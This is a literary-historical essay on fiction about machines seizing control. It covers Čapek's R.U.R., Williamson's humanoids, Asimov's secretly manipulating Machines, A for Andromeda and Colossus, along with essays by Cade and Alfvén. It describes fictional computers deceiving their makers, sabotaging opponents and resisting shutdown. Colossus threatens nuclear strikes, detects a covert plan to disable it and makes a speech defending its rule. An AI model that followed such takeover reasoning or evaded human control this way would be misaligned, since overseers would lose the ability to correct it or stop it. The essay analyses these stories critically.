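# Fred Hoyle's A for Andromeda and early fiction about machines taking control

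## Machines that take control in fiction before 1961

*A for Andromeda* is a 1961 BBC television serial and 1962 novel by the British astronomer Fred Hoyle and the scriptwriter John Elliot. In it, scientists build a computer from instructions in a radio signal from space, and one of them comes to believe that the computer means to take over humanity. It is a takeover story, one in which machines gain, or nearly gain, lasting control over people. The machines in such stories range from artificial factory hands to a single computer in a vault. Four questions make the stories easier to compare: who made the machine and for what purpose, how it gains power, which people help it, and what could stop it.

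The idea of machines taking control is older than the computer. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), the people of an imaginary country destroy their machinery after a philosopher argues that machines might evolve consciousness and enslave humans. The mathematician Alan Turing mentioned Butler's book in a 1951 lecture when he said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

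### Cheap workers

In *R.U.R.*, the Czech writer Karel Čapek (1921) introduced the word "robot", which he credited to his brother Josef. The initials stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that makes artificial workers on a remote island and sells them worldwide. The factory makes the robots from a synthetic substance that behaves like living tissue, rather than metal. It spins nerves and veins from this substance and assembles the parts much as a car plant would. The robots look so human that Helena Glory, a visitor in the opening scene, mistakes a robot typist for a woman and then the managers for robots. According to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, Čapek wrote the play in 1920, it opened in Prague early in 1921, and its first English translator, Paul Selver, merged two of the robots into one and toned down the ending. David Wyllie's later translation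 is complete.

The robots' makers want different things. Old Rossum, a biologist, set out to make a man in order to prove that nobody needed God. His nephew thought like an engineer and left out whatever a worker could do without, including pleasure and the fear of death. Harry Domin, who runs the company when the play opens, wants to abolish labour. He tells Helena that within ten years goods will cost nothing and nobody will live in poverty. Alquist, the company's builder, later reminds him that the shareholders only wanted their dividend.

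The takeover begins because robots are cheaper than human workers. A robot costs 120 dollars with its clothes, down from 10,000 dollars fifteen years earlier, and less than a cent an hour to keep. It replaces two and a half workers. Factories that buy robots cut their costs and dismiss their staff, while factories that hold out go bankrupt. A single order from Hamburg is for 15,000 robots. A few robots already grind their teeth or smash whatever they are holding. The managers call this "robot cramp", attribute it to a production fault and scrap them.

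The next act takes place ten years later. When workers rose up and began smashing the robots, people gave the robots weapons for self-defence, and the robots killed many of the rioters. Governments have since bought robots as soldiers. Helena, now married to Domin, reads in a week-old newspaper that robot troops have massacred more than 700,000 civilians in a Balkan war, and she notices that a human commander ordered it. Women everywhere have stopped having children. The characters have no medical explanation, and Dr Gall, the head of research, can only suggest that people are no longer needed in a world full of robots.

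Gall has also been altering robots in secret. Helena first came to the island to free them, and she both pities and fears them. She begged Gall to give them something like a soul, hoping that robots who understood people would hate them less. Gall, who loves her, changed what he calls their irritability, but some of the altered robots came to hate people more. One of them, Radius, breaks the factory's moulds, refuses to work, and tells Helena that he wants to be the master of people. Such robots are usually scrapped, but Helena writes a note that saves him.

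The first robot union appears in Le Havre, where a firm has bought Damon, the best of Gall's altered robots. On the island, the managers go a week without post or telegrams. When the mail boat arrives on time, they drink to punctuality, believing that order has returned. The boat carries only leaflets, which call on the robots of the world to exterminate mankind, keep the factories, railways and mines, and go back to work. Robots surround the house, cut off its power and kill everyone inside except Alquist, whom Radius spares because he works with his hands.

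During the siege in Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the managers argue about whose fault the revolt is. Gall blames his alterations to the robots. Busman, the commercial director, replies that Gall changed a few hundred at most, perhaps one in a million, and that the real cause was the number of robots, which demand determined and no manager could have limited. Busman is right about the proportions, but Radius and Damon, the two robots Čapek shows in command, both belong to Gall's few hundred. The small altered group seems to have supplied the will to revolt, and the huge number of ordinary robots, many with military training, supplied the strength. People helped create both conditions. Čapek thought critics put too much emphasis on the machines; Seton Hill University quotes his reply that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

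The robots cannot reproduce, they last twenty years at most, and only old Rossum's manuscript explains how to make them. Domin has been relying on these weaknesses. If the robots revolted, he would sail off with the manuscript, leave the factory idle for a month and wait for them to give in. On the morning of the attack, Helena burns both copies of the manuscript. The men have told her nothing about the revolt or Domin's plan. She believes that human births stopped because of the robots, and Gall has just told her that nobody dares propose ending production because the public would lynch anyone who did. Without the formula the factory will have to close, and she hopes that they can all leave the island and start again.

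A few hours later Busman thinks of offering the manuscript to the robots in return for safe passage for the thirty or so people on the island. The others agree to sell, but Domin opens the safe and finds it empty. Gall knows most of the recipe by heart, but not how to make two essential ingredients, and working them out again could take years. The fire has therefore destroyed the only thing the humans could bargain with. Two of them take some comfort that the robots will now die out and that a few surviving savages could inherit the earth, but Alquist is the only human who survives.

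In the last act of Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the robots face extinction because their machines produce only lumps of bloody flesh. A committee of robots begs, bribes and threatens Alquist to make him rediscover the secret of their manufacture. He is a builder and cannot do it, and the robots have killed the scientists who might have. Damon, one of the robots, lies down to be dissected, without result. The play closes on two of Gall's later robots, Primus and a second Helena, each of whom offers to die in the other's place. Alquist sends them out into the world as a new Adam and Eve. Čapek leaves open whether they can have children.

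### Servants that guard people from harm

Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" appeared in the July 1947 issue of the American magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*, and Sam Moskowitz later reprinted it in the anthology *Doorway Into Time*. In the story, small black mechanical servants called humanoids take over a town without a shot being fired. One central brain on a distant planet, Wing IV, controls them all. Their built-in rule, the Prime Directive, is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm".

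Underhill, who sells clumsier household androids in the town of Two Rivers, finds the humanoids' new showroom on his way home. The next morning a humanoid is waiting in his office with a legal form. It asks him to assign his property to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for its service, and says that each home in town will get a unit on free trial, after which most people will be glad to sign. It tells him he has no real choice, since human business is no longer necessary. He refuses. But his customers want refunds, a salesman resigns because his own humanoid has told him he need not work, and the bank, which has seen the Institute's assets, calls in his loans. When he returns to the bank to plead for more time, humanoids are standing at the counter, and humanoids later assist the judge and lawyers in his bankruptcy. At home his wife Aurora has accepted the free trial and is delighted with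 it.

People help this takeover mostly by accepting a good offer. Afterwards the humanoids impose prohibitions, giving a reason for each. They consider driving too dangerous for human beings, along with Underhill's tools, his son's football and skates, and wooden building blocks, which are hard and might splinter. Underhill cannot work his own bath taps or open a window, because someone might drown or jump. Aurora loses her stove, her needles and her sweets, and then her novels, because they deal with unhappy people in dangerous situations. Underhill's daughter gives up the violin, though nobody has forbidden it, because she will never play as well as a humanoid and sees no use in trying.

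The humanoids use drugs, hypnosis and brain surgery on people who stay unhappy. Underhill learns this from their inventor, Sledge, an ill and shabby old man who is Aurora's lodger. The humanoids are alien only in that Sledge made them on another planet, 109 light-years away, which people had settled. He had discovered a new physical force, and the weapons that others built from it wrecked the planet. Out of guilt he designed machines that nobody could ever turn to war or crime. For the same reason he built their central brain to resist all human interference.

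That protection worked against Sledge. An intruder once reached his office and tried to kill him. After the humanoids operated on the man, he lay grinning and said how much he liked them. Sledge went out to see what they had done to the planet and found people with nothing left to do. When he tried to rewrite the Prime Directive, the humanoids kept him away from the controls and exiled him. He had also written in a personal exemption that forbade them to enter his rooms, touch him or interfere with him unless he asked. They honour it in Two Rivers, so he and Underhill can assemble a weapon in the flat above the garage, a beam meant to destroy the central brain by setting off nuclear fusion in the seas of Wing IV.

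Sledge and Underhill fire the weapon, and nothing happens. The humanoids had learned about shielding from the screen that the would-be assassin wore, and had shielded their own brain. They had known about the weapon from the start and let Sledge finish it because they wanted fusion as a source of power. He had counted on their inability to invent anything, and in a sense he was right, since they relied on him to develop fusion. Beaten and close to death, he gives up his exemption. The next day he is cheerful in hospital with a bandaged head, and a humanoid says that a brain tumour had made him imagine he was their creator. Underhill knows this is a lie, but he tells the humanoid driving him home that he is perfectly happy and needs no operation.

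The humanoids never break their rule. They refuse a person's order only when it conflicts with protecting people, a priority Sledge himself gave them. When he collapses after his weapon fails, the humanoid beside him does not move, because his exemption forbids it to help him as well as to hinder him. Underhill has to ask for the doctor himself, and then it obeys at once. The trouble is the wording of the Prime Directive, which sets no limit on how much protection is enough and leaves no room for a person who would rather take a risk. *Astounding Science Fiction* printed a line under the title making this point, that serving mankind was good but protecting it was destruction. Radius in *R.U.R.* wants to be master, but nothing in Williamson's story suggests that the humanoids want anything beyond carrying out their instructions, so there is no grievance to settle and nobody to bargain with.

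In a 1991 interview, Williamson said he wrote the story just after the Second World War, influenced by the atomic bomb and a general feeling that inventions made with the best intentions might have disastrous results in the long run. In his notes, the theme was that a perfect machine would prove perfectly destructive. Only much later, he connected the story with his early childhood on a remote ranch in Mexico, where his mother, frightened of what might happen to him, kept him too long in a crib. He said he had felt overprotected by "people whom I couldn't hate because I loved them". That may be why the humanoids' kindness is much more convincing than Domin's plans for mankind.

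Williamson returned to the humanoids in a 1948 serial, which became the novel *The Humanoids* (1949). His editor, John W. Campbell, wanted people to fight back with psychic powers, and in the novel a physicist, Clay Forester, joins a band of telepaths and teleporters who try to change the Prime Directive, but they lose. One of Forester's staff helps the humanoids build a second brain that can master these powers too, and after thirty years of treatment Forester wakes up content. Kirkus Reviews found the novel more hopeful than the earlier story. Williamson had meant the ending as a tragedy told by people the machines had brainwashed into happiness, and he complained that no two of about fifty newspaper reviewers read it the same way.

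### Computers that stay in one place

A computer of 1950 filled a room and could not walk into a house as a robot or a humanoid can, so a writer who wanted one to rule had to give it power through the people who acted on its answers. Isaac Asimov did this in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), one of his robot stories. The first law in these stories forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. Four great computers, the Machines, plan the world's economy, one for each region. The head of the world government notices small errors, such as a steel surplus and a canal behind schedule, and suspects sabotage by a movement that opposes the Machines. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have extended the first law from single human beings to humanity as a whole, and have concluded that humanity would suffer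 without them. So they arrange minor losses that remove their opponents from their positions, and keep quiet about it because the truth would make people unhappy.

This is close to the Prime Directive, and again the machines take control without disobeying. Calvin, though, thinks the result may be wonderful, since it ends war and economic collapse. The Machines interfere far less than the humanoids do, and people still run their factories and believe they are in charge. That makes the takeover easier to live with but harder to undo, because hardly anyone knows there is anything to resist.

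The machine in Philip K. Dick's novel *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960) is more openly violent. After a nuclear war, a world government called Unity lets a computer, Vulcan 3, set its policy, on the theory that a machine will be impartial. One official, Jason Dill, controls what information reaches it. On the advice of an older computer, Vulcan 2, he withholds all news of the Healers, a popular movement against machine rule. Vulcan 3 infers from the gaps in its information that someone is hiding something, and it builds flying weapons that can see and kill on its behalf. A regional director eventually joins the Healers, and they destroy Vulcan 3. Vulcan 2 turns out to have started the movement, so the people who stopped Vulcan 3 by force, after withholding information had failed, were doing what another machine wanted.

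Neither story appears in the one survey of such fiction from the period, Marcia Ascher's *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (1962), published in the December issue of the trade magazine *Computers and Automation*. Ascher, who taught mathematics and physics at Ithaca College in New York State, concluded that domination by machines was an early theme that "no longer seems to be a major theme". Her examples are an 1893 story by Ambrose Bierce in which a chess-playing machine strangles its maker, a 1926 story by Edmond Hamilton about a metal brain that builds giants to conquer the world, and *Erewhon*. In most of the newer stories, she saw an insistence that people remained responsible for inventing things, making decisions and giving instructions with care. She thought the public might still be uneasy, and quoted a local newspaper that had reassured its readers in 1961 that "one can always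 pull out the plug".

Her evidence is fairly thin for a claim about a whole literature. The article has 38 references, and 28 are works of fiction. Of those, 23 come from American periodicals, including six from *Computers and Automation*. She also said she was leaving out robots, noting that computers in fiction seldom move about, though she granted that the true descendants of the old rebellious machines should include robots. This excludes the humanoids. She added that even among robots, Asimov's laws had done a good deal to establish the servant who does not rebel.

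Ascher defined domination as machines becoming conscious and turning on their makers. That describes *R.U.R.* well enough, but neither Williamson's story nor Asimov's. Several stories she files under other headings come close to a takeover without a revolt. In Fritz Leiber's *The Silver Eggheads* (1961), authors smash the machines that write all fiction and then discover that they can no longer write. In a story by Robert Wells, a taxpayer finds that the head of the revenue service is a computer, because no human brain can follow the system any longer. She gives stories about computers that carry out faulty instructions to the letter their own heading. Ascher saw the difficulty herself when discussing real computers. She wrote that people might keep the final decision, but that it was only a last obvious step once someone had written the program and settled which information counted. Her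 finding therefore holds only for revolts by conscious computers in a small, largely American set of printed stories. That set does not include *A for Andromeda*, which the BBC had broadcast the year before.

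## The alien computer in A for Andromeda and its sequel, 1961–62

Fred Hoyle was already a novelist when the BBC approached him. His first novel, *The Black Cloud* (1957), is about a cloud of interstellar gas that threatens the Earth and turns out to be intelligent. The BBC broadcast a radio version that December and wanted to televise the story, but Hoyle had signed away the film rights. Norman James, a BBC designer who hoped to become a producer, asked about Hoyle's next novel, *Ossian's Ride* (1958), and learned that Hoyle was interested in writing something new for television. James brought in John Elliot, the assistant head of the BBC's script department, and Hoyle outlined a serial for them.

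Hoyle took the idea from the astronomy of his day. In 1960 the American astronomer Frank Drake began Project Ozma, pointing a radio telescope at two nearby stars to listen for artificial signals. It was one of the first experiments in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and it found nothing. Auxiliary Memory's *Forgotten Science Fiction* mentions that Nikola Tesla had already suggested radio contact in 1896, and that in 1924 radio stations kept five-minute silences so that astronomers could listen for signals from Mars. Darling, in *A For Andromeda*, names the giant radio telescope at Jodrell Bank in England as another inspiration. In Hoyle's story, a new British telescope picks up an artificial signal by accident during a trial run.

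The BBC offered Hoyle 250 guineas for the idea. He calculated that it should be 1,000, and they settled on 700. Elliot wrote the scripts in the spring of 1961 and then the novel, although Hoyle's name comes first on the cover. The blog Oikofuge, which has reviewed much of Hoyle's fiction, finds the novel's style quite unlike that of his solo novels and concludes that he supplied the plot and some of the science. Hoyle had pictured Andromeda, the artificial human of the title, as androgynous. Elliot made her a young woman, and Julie Christie, then a drama student, played her.

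The audience grew from 7.5 million for the first episode, on 3 October 1961, to 12.9 million by the end of the seven-week run. Critics were divided, and the *Daily Herald*'s reviewer said after the first episode that he would not watch the other six. Many viewers told the BBC's researchers that the serial was slow and too full of scientific terms, but they liked it more once Andromeda appeared. The BBC later discarded its recordings, as it did with much of its drama at the time. Only the sixth episode survives nearly complete, along with the sound of the seventh and a few short clips, so the novel is now the main record of the story.

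### A machine too useful to switch off

The story begins in 1970, in a Britain that depends on the United States for its defence. Nicoll (2018), in *Static Connection*, describes the new telescope at Bouldershaw Fell as the one achievement the country can still be proud of. John Fleming and Dennis Bridger designed it under Professor Ernest Reinhart. Shortly before its official opening, the telescope picks up a complicated, repeating signal from the direction of Andromeda. Fleming recognises binary code and, with the help of computers in London, finds that the message has three parts: the design of a computer far more powerful than any on Earth, a program for it, and data for the program.

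A suspicious government minister asks Fleming whether strangers "in some distant part of the galaxy" would be likely to send plans for a type of machine that people already have. Fleming can only answer that they did. The government decides to build the computer at Thorness, a rocket research establishment in Scotland, under the Ministry of Defence and with the American military observing. To keep the message secret, the government stores it in a safe there and allows no copies anywhere else.

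Once the scientists switch the computer on, it starts to question them, beginning with scientific analogies and moving on to specific questions about humans and their physiology, according to Skulls in the Stars' *The Andromeda Anthology, by Fred Hoyle and John Elliot* (2025). From the answers it works out the chemistry and genetics of life on Earth. It then gives instructions for making living cells, and the biologist Madeleine Dawnay joins the team to carry them out. By 1971 her work has produced a jellyfish-like creature with one huge eye. The scientists call it Cyclops, and the computer can communicate with it electrically.

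The design also includes two high-voltage terminals, one on each side of the computer's main display, whose purpose nobody can explain. Fleming realises that they can affect the brains of people standing nearby. He warns the others, but they carry on. One evening Christine, a young assistant working alone with the machine, takes hold of both terminals as if in a trance, and the current kills her. The authorities treat her death as an accident.

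The computer's next instructions are for a complete human embryo. Fleming demands that the team kill it, but within months it has grown into a woman who looks exactly like Christine apart from her blonde hair. The computer had taken the pattern of a human body from Christine as she died. The scientists name the woman Andromeda. She learns to speak with alarming speed and communicates with the machine through the terminals. The computer destroys Cyclops, which it no longer needs.

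The project gives the government very little it can use until Andromeda arrives. She and the computer design an interceptor that shoots down one of the missiles a foreign power has been sending over Britain in orbit to show its strength. When she disobeys the computer, it burns her hands as a punishment, then supplies the formula for an enzyme that heals damaged tissue. It also starts working on the country's economic problems.

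Everyone in authority now has a reason to keep the machine running. Vineyard (2022), in *A FOR ANDROMEDA [and] ANDROMEDA BREAKTHROUGH* describes the prime minister and the military as seeing it only as a way to recover Britain's lost glories. Nicoll is harsher and thinks these politicians would accept even the extermination of humanity, provided it came after their own deaths. Intel, a secretive international trading group unrelated to the chip maker founded in 1968, wants whatever it can sell. It has been paying Bridger for the project's secrets, and he falls from a cliff to his death when Judy Adamson, a security agent posing as a press officer, confronts him. The government later makes a deal with Intel for the rights to the enzyme.

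Fleming objects to all of this, and the authorities ban him from the computer. Dawnay, who has also begun to have doubts, enters a program for him that is meant to convince the machine that Andromeda is dead. Andromeda soon finds and reverses it. The computer then corrupts the formula for the enzyme, and Dawnay and her assistants fall ill.

Accounts disagree about whom the computer meant to poison. *A for Andromeda*, an online synopsis, describes the enzyme as a failed attempt to kill Fleming that killed some of the laboratory staff. Vineyard says the computer was trying to kill Dawnay because she had questioned it. Dawnay seems the more likely target, since she was working with the enzyme and had just entered the false program, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Fleming works out the correct formula in time to save her.

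By 1972 the signal from space has stopped. Fleming, Dawnay, Reinhart and Adamson now agree that Andromeda is a danger, but the military controls the project. She tries to kill Fleming and fails, then confesses to him that she is the computer's slave and that it is working to take over humanity. He tricks his way into the computer room and wrecks the machine with an axe. Free of its influence, Andromeda opens the safe and burns the message. The two of them escape to a nearby island, pursued by soldiers, and she falls into a deep pool in a cave there and seems to drown. The government's secrecy had kept the project from outside criticism, but it also meant that burning the message could apparently end it.

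### Fleming's argument

Fleming can make his case without knowing anything about the senders. A computer does what its design and program make it do. The team at Thorness built the machine but wrote neither, so it must serve the purposes of whoever did, and those purposes may exclude the team. After the missile crisis he becomes more specific and, according to Tropedia's *A for Andromeda*, believes that the computer and Andromeda plan to make the world dependent on them and eventually supersede humanity.

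For a long time Fleming's colleagues mostly carry on with the project despite his objections. Dawnay takes the chance to create life in a laboratory and has second thoughts only after Andromeda has become powerful. Reinhart, weary and under pressure from every side, stays with the project and comes to agree with Fleming only after the military has taken over. The government argues that the machine works, since it has produced a missile defence and a medicine, and that the country that owns it could dominate the world.

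Nicoll gives a better reply that was defensible among people thinking about SETI at the time. Civilisations separated by interstellar distances cannot invade one another, so they would have to settle for peaceful conversation, and it is hard to see how a message could do much damage. Hoyle's plot counters this argument, because the senders need no ships if the recipients provide the factory, the electricity and the raw materials.

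The government's reply is weaker than it looks, because a hostile machine that needed time and protection would offer missiles and medicines just as a friendly one might. The gifts show a good deal about the machine's abilities but almost nothing about its purpose.

Fleming's argument also has a gap, because an unknown purpose is not necessarily hostile, and he has no evidence against the computer on the day it starts up. He does have reason to be cautious, since with every answer the machine finds out more about its builders while they find out nothing about the senders. The evidence comes later, with the terminals, Christine's death and the poisoned enzyme, and by the time it is strong he has lost the power to act on it. Skulls in the Stars found him so arrogant, sexist and drunken that his concerns were hard to credit. He eventually wins Andromeda over through her feelings, though according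 to Nicoll she can find no valid answer to the computer's argument that humanity was as good as dead once it had built the machine.

### Senders who are out of reach

Sources disagree about where the signal comes from. SF Encyclopedia's *A for Andromeda* and Skulls in the Stars both place its origin in the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away. The online synopsis contradicts itself by giving both the galaxy's catalogue number and a distance of 200 light-years. In the novel, the signal seems to come from a star in our own galaxy, in the direction of the constellation. The novel's minister speaks of "the galaxy" as if he and the senders shared it, and Time's review of the book gives the distance as a thousand million million miles. That is about 170 light-years, close to the 200 in the publisher's description, which Risingshadow's *A for Andromeda* reproduces.

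Even at 200 light-years, a question to the senders would take two centuries to arrive, and the reply would take two more. The signal must also have left around 1770, before anyone on Earth had a radio, so the senders cannot have known who would receive it. The computer asks so many questions because a message that has to work on any planet cannot describe the local forms of life, but it can carry the design for a machine that finds out about them. Nobody could pick up the signal without fairly advanced electronics, which partly answers the minister.

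The team at Thorness can follow the plans without understanding them, whereas the inventor in "With Folded Hands" knew what he had built and why, and the managers in *R.U.R.* had been using their recipe for years. The team can't tell a fault from an intended function, so they find the terminals puzzling rather than dangerous until the terminals kill someone. If the designer made a mistake, nobody can ask about it or have it corrected. The builders can only run the machine as instructed or destroy it, and for most of the story the government refuses to consider destroying it.

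Auxiliary Memory suggests that *A for Andromeda* deserves attention as the first story to explore its idea, but also points to an earlier story about people building a machine from alien instructions. In the American film *This Island Earth* (1955), based on a novel by Raymond F. Jones, the instructions turn out to come from aliens nearby, who use the machine to test whether the scientists are worth contacting. These aliens can speak for themselves, and their machine does not try to rule anyone. Hoyle and Elliot's 1961 story seems to be the first in which people build a computer from a radio message sent from the stars and the computer then pursues its own purpose among them, although an earlier example could still turn up in a magazine.

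### The sequel's new explanation

According to *With John Elliot*, a page on a website about Hoyle, the first scripts were strong enough that work on a sequel began before the original serial went into production. The sequel, *The Andromeda Breakthrough*, ran for six episodes from 28 June to 2 August 1962, all of which survive. Susan Hampshire replaced Christie, and the novel followed in 1964.

Andromeda turns out to be alive. Intel abducts her and Fleming and takes them to Azaran, a small Middle Eastern oil state, where it has built a second computer from plans stolen before the fire at Thorness. Dawnay is there too, and Intel wants all three to make the machine work. The new computer gains influence over Mademoiselle Gamboule, one of Intel's people in Azaran, and Intel backs a military coup against the president.

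Meanwhile violent storms spread around the world, and the atmosphere begins to thin. The cause is a bacterium in the oceans that Dawnay had made at Thorness using information from the message. Fleming had destroyed the first machine, but only after it had set off the disaster.

Dawnay develops a second bacterium that destroys the first. Kaufman, Intel's agent, plans to sell the remedy, which would put Britain in the company's debt. In The Silver Scream's account of the last episode, Dawnay urges the president to announce at the United Nations that the remedy is a gift from Azaran. The president's supporters overthrow Intel, and the remedy goes out to the world.

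Fleming also finds a way to bring the machine under human control and discovers why the senders transmitted the message. The senders had concluded that civilisations around yellow stars, such as the Sun, tend to wipe themselves out with nuclear weapons or by other means. SF Encyclopedia's *Andromeda Breakthrough, The* explains that they were not simply malicious and were trying to reform such societies with "salutary shocks", but calls this implausible. Oikofuge calls it unconvincing "ret-conning", or changing the facts of an earlier story in a later one, and suspects that the twist is there to deliver a moral about science and scientists.

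The complaint is mostly fair. In the first novel, as Nicoll reads it, Andromeda openly tells Fleming that the plan is to replace human beings with the computer's creator, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the machine meant to shock humanity for its own good. Auxiliary Memory, however, thought that Hoyle and Elliot had destroyed the computer before revealing its real mission. That left some room for a new explanation, especially as Andromeda may have known only what the machine had given her. Hoyle and Elliot started the sequel early, but that does not show that they already had this explanation in mind. Oikofuge wonders whether Elliot was already planning the sequel's storms when he filled the first novel with worsening Scottish weather, but Elliot could have planned the weather without having decided on the motive.

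The new motive replaces the idea that the senders wanted to conquer the Earth. It does much less to weaken Fleming's original argument that people who run a machine for unknown senders are serving purposes they cannot check. He learns the purpose only after people have built two computers, Christine has died and the air has begun to thin. Senders who would risk all that to improve a planet are not obviously safer than invaders. The sequel does offer another way to deal with the danger. At Thorness Fleming saw no safe course except to destroy the computer with an axe, but in Azaran he finds a way to control the machine and keep it. The last struggle is with Intel over who will own the remedy.

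## Colossus and other computer rulers, 1965–1977

Fleming can wreck the computer at Thorness with an axe because its builders work in the same room as the machine. In *Colossus* (1966), the first novel by the British writer D. F. Jones, a government seals its computer inside the Rocky Mountains so that nobody can get near it.

Charles Forbin has spent twelve years leading two or three thousand scientists in building Colossus, a machine that will control the nuclear weapons of the United States of North America and answer an attack without waiting for a human decision. In the first chapter, which BingeBooks reproduces, Forbin tells the President that the machine is ready and then tries to slow him down. He admits that he is going "more by instinct than anything I can prove". He recalls an insecticide that killed the natural enemies of the red mite, so that the mites multiplied and the army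 had to burn thousands of acres. The makers could withdraw the insecticide, but nobody will be able to withdraw Colossus because it is designed for what Forbin calls "unstoppability".

The President orders Forbin to switch on Colossus in two days. The President longs to be rid of the responsibility for millions of lives, and tells Forbin that Colossus will relieve him of it. In *Every Insufferable AI Guy Should Be Forced To Watch This Classic ‘70s Thriller*, an essay for the 55th anniversary of the film version, Hill sees the same wish today in people who want power without responsibility and let flawed algorithms decide for them. The President fits that description well, since he expects to keep his office and the credit.

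### Why nobody can switch it off

A deterrent works only if the enemy believes that retaliation will follow whatever happens. Forbin's team therefore designed Colossus so that no saboteur, bomb or frightened president could interrupt its response. Kirkus Reviews quoted the novel's claim that "no human being can touch Colossus". But these defences also stop a government that has changed its mind, because it would have to use the same methods as an enemy trying to disarm it. The team also handed the final inspection over to Colossus, because researchers found that it could check its own workings better than they could. After three days, it reported that it was satisfied.

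Colossus soon reports a second computer, Guardian, which the Soviet Union has built for the same purpose, and asks for a link to it. Forbin did not expect the machine to ask for anything, but the request seems compatible with defence, and both governments agree. The two computers begin with simple mathematics and quickly reach theories that no scientist can follow. The leaders fear for their secrets and cut the link. Each computer then fires a missile at the other's country and refuses to stop it until the link is restored. The leaders give in, and the computers destroy both missiles in flight, but the explosions still kill thousands.

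The computers' makers have already given them the weapons and locked everyone else out, so the machines do not have to seize anything. After that, people help them mostly out of fear. Soviet agents behead Guardian's designer, Kupri, on its orders. Both countries aim their missiles at the rest of the world, and Forbin, under constant surveillance, becomes the machine's spokesman.

Before Kupri died, he and Forbin had agreed on a way to fight back. Nobody can reach the computers, but people still service the missiles, and technicians could secretly disable the warheads during routine maintenance. Forbin persuades Colossus that he needs private nights with a woman, and his colleague Cleo Markham, posing as his lover, carries messages to the others. The plan is sensible, since Colossus could not punish anyone without missiles, but it has to be kept secret for a long time from a machine that watches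 almost everything. Colossus detects the sabotage, sets off one of the doctored warheads in its silo and destroys Los Angeles with a Soviet missile. Forbin begs it to kill him. It replies that in time he will respect and even love it. "Never!" he says, but the novel's last word is "Never?"

### The film

Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), written by James Bridges, keeps most of this plot. In the film the link comes back too late to save a Soviet oil field and a nearby town. The Americans tell the press that a test missile went off course and destroyed itself, and the Soviets blame a meteorite, so the public doesn't learn that the computers have begun giving orders.

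The film also adds a scene in which programmers try to overload Colossus with a doctored test program, and it has them shot. Replacing the warheads' triggers with fakes is expected to take three years, but then Colossus orders the missiles aimed at new targets, which gives the technicians an excuse to open them. They celebrate, but Colossus has been watching and explodes two missiles where they stand. Los Angeles survives. The pretended affair becomes a real one. USC Scalar's *Colossus* criticizes the film for taking away Markham's part in running the machine and leaving her to carry messages.

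The film cost two million dollars. Universal opened it in one New York cinema without publicity, and it took $7,473 in its first week. It took $308,828 in total in the cinemas that *Variety* tracked, less than a sixth of its budget. Critics liked it better than the public did. Vincent Canby of *The New York Times* found it full of humour and intelligence, though Dave Kehr of the *Chicago Reader* thought it lacked an effective ending. It received a Hugo nomination. USC Scalar describes its warning as too obvious and implausible to have much force. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* calls it neat and well made, and gives most praise to the scenes of the computer in its vast caverns.

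### The machine's case for its rule

The film closes with a speech of about three minutes in which Colossus offers the world "the peace of plenty and content, or the peace of unburied death". It says that it was built to prevent war and has done so, and that it killed thousands to save millions later. It promises to end famine, overpopulation and disease, and says that freedom is an illusion and that people will lose nothing except their pride. It predicts that people will come to defend it out of self-interest, and that Forbin himself will regard it "not only with respect and awe, but with love". Forbin answers "Never!", this time without the question mark.

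That is a weaker argument than the speech. Forbin's own government built Colossus because it did not trust people with the decision to go to war, and he never disputes the machine's arithmetic. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Report Card* (2019) criticizes the film for not acknowledging that ending war is a good thing. According to SF Encyclopedia, the film's message is that people should stay human and idiotic, even at the risk of a third world war, rather than hand their autonomy to machines.

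The plot supports a better reply. Colossus has killed thousands of people and only predicts that it will save millions. In both the novel and the film, only the computers launch nuclear attacks. Its peace also depends on it always being right, because nobody can correct it anymore. Sci-fi Interfaces regrets that Forbin never asks Colossus whether it is now at war with humanity itself.

Colossus may still be right that people will come to love it. Hipple (2020), in *Encounters with Emergent Deities*, finds this forecast alarmingly believable and Forbin's defiance hollow. CrimeReads' *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI* (2026) points to a shot, only seconds long, of a boy waiting for the machine's announcement in a T-shirt with the Colossus logo. The boy apparently approves of Colossus, and someone is presumably selling the shirts. The article compares this with the warning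 of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote in September 2026 that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and guesses that both companies have logo T-shirts too. Forbin and the President help Colossus under threat, but the shot suggests that other people support it willingly, which would make it less dependent on its missiles.

### Rivalry between nations

In the same year as Jones's novel, C. M. Cade reached a similar conclusion in non-fiction. lukeprog (2012) quotes him at length in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Cade expected political leaders to realise slowly that people could build machines with superhuman powers of thought. Building one would take a major national effort, so a country that had built one would want to use it fully, including for major policy decisions. If the government limited the information it gave the machine, it would get worse advice,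 but if it set no limits, it would in effect have surrendered control of the country.

Cade thought competition between nations would lead to government by machine. A nation under a superior, unemotional intelligence would quickly come to dominate the world, so somebody was bound to build one. The other major nations would then have to accept "mechanical ministers" of their own or submit to countries that had. He expected this to end in a single dictatorship over the whole Earth.

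According to lukeprog, Cade and Jones argued the same thing, and rivalry explains why both superpowers in *Colossus* build their machines. But Cade's machines gain power because their advice is good and a government that ignores it falls behind, so they need neither missiles nor a wish to rule. Cade also imagines one country's machine beating the others, whereas Colossus and Guardian join forces and neither country wins. *Vulcan's Hammer* had already shown the trouble with limiting a machine's information.

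Cade's argument assumes that rivals cannot agree to hold back. In *Colossus* they do agree, but only to cut a link between two machines that already control the weapons. Real governments have started earlier, at least on nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks reports that China publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of these weapons, and calls the agreement a valuable first step. It covers the decision that Jones's President gives away, but not the slower transfer of economic and political decisions that worried Cade.

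### Rule without missiles

The Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén described such a slow transfer in *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966), which he published under the name Olof Johannesson. It is written as a history from the far future. Computers gradually take over administration and then government because they do the work better, and people are glad to let them. When the system breaks down, society collapses and most people die. The survivors rebuild the computers because they know no other way to live.

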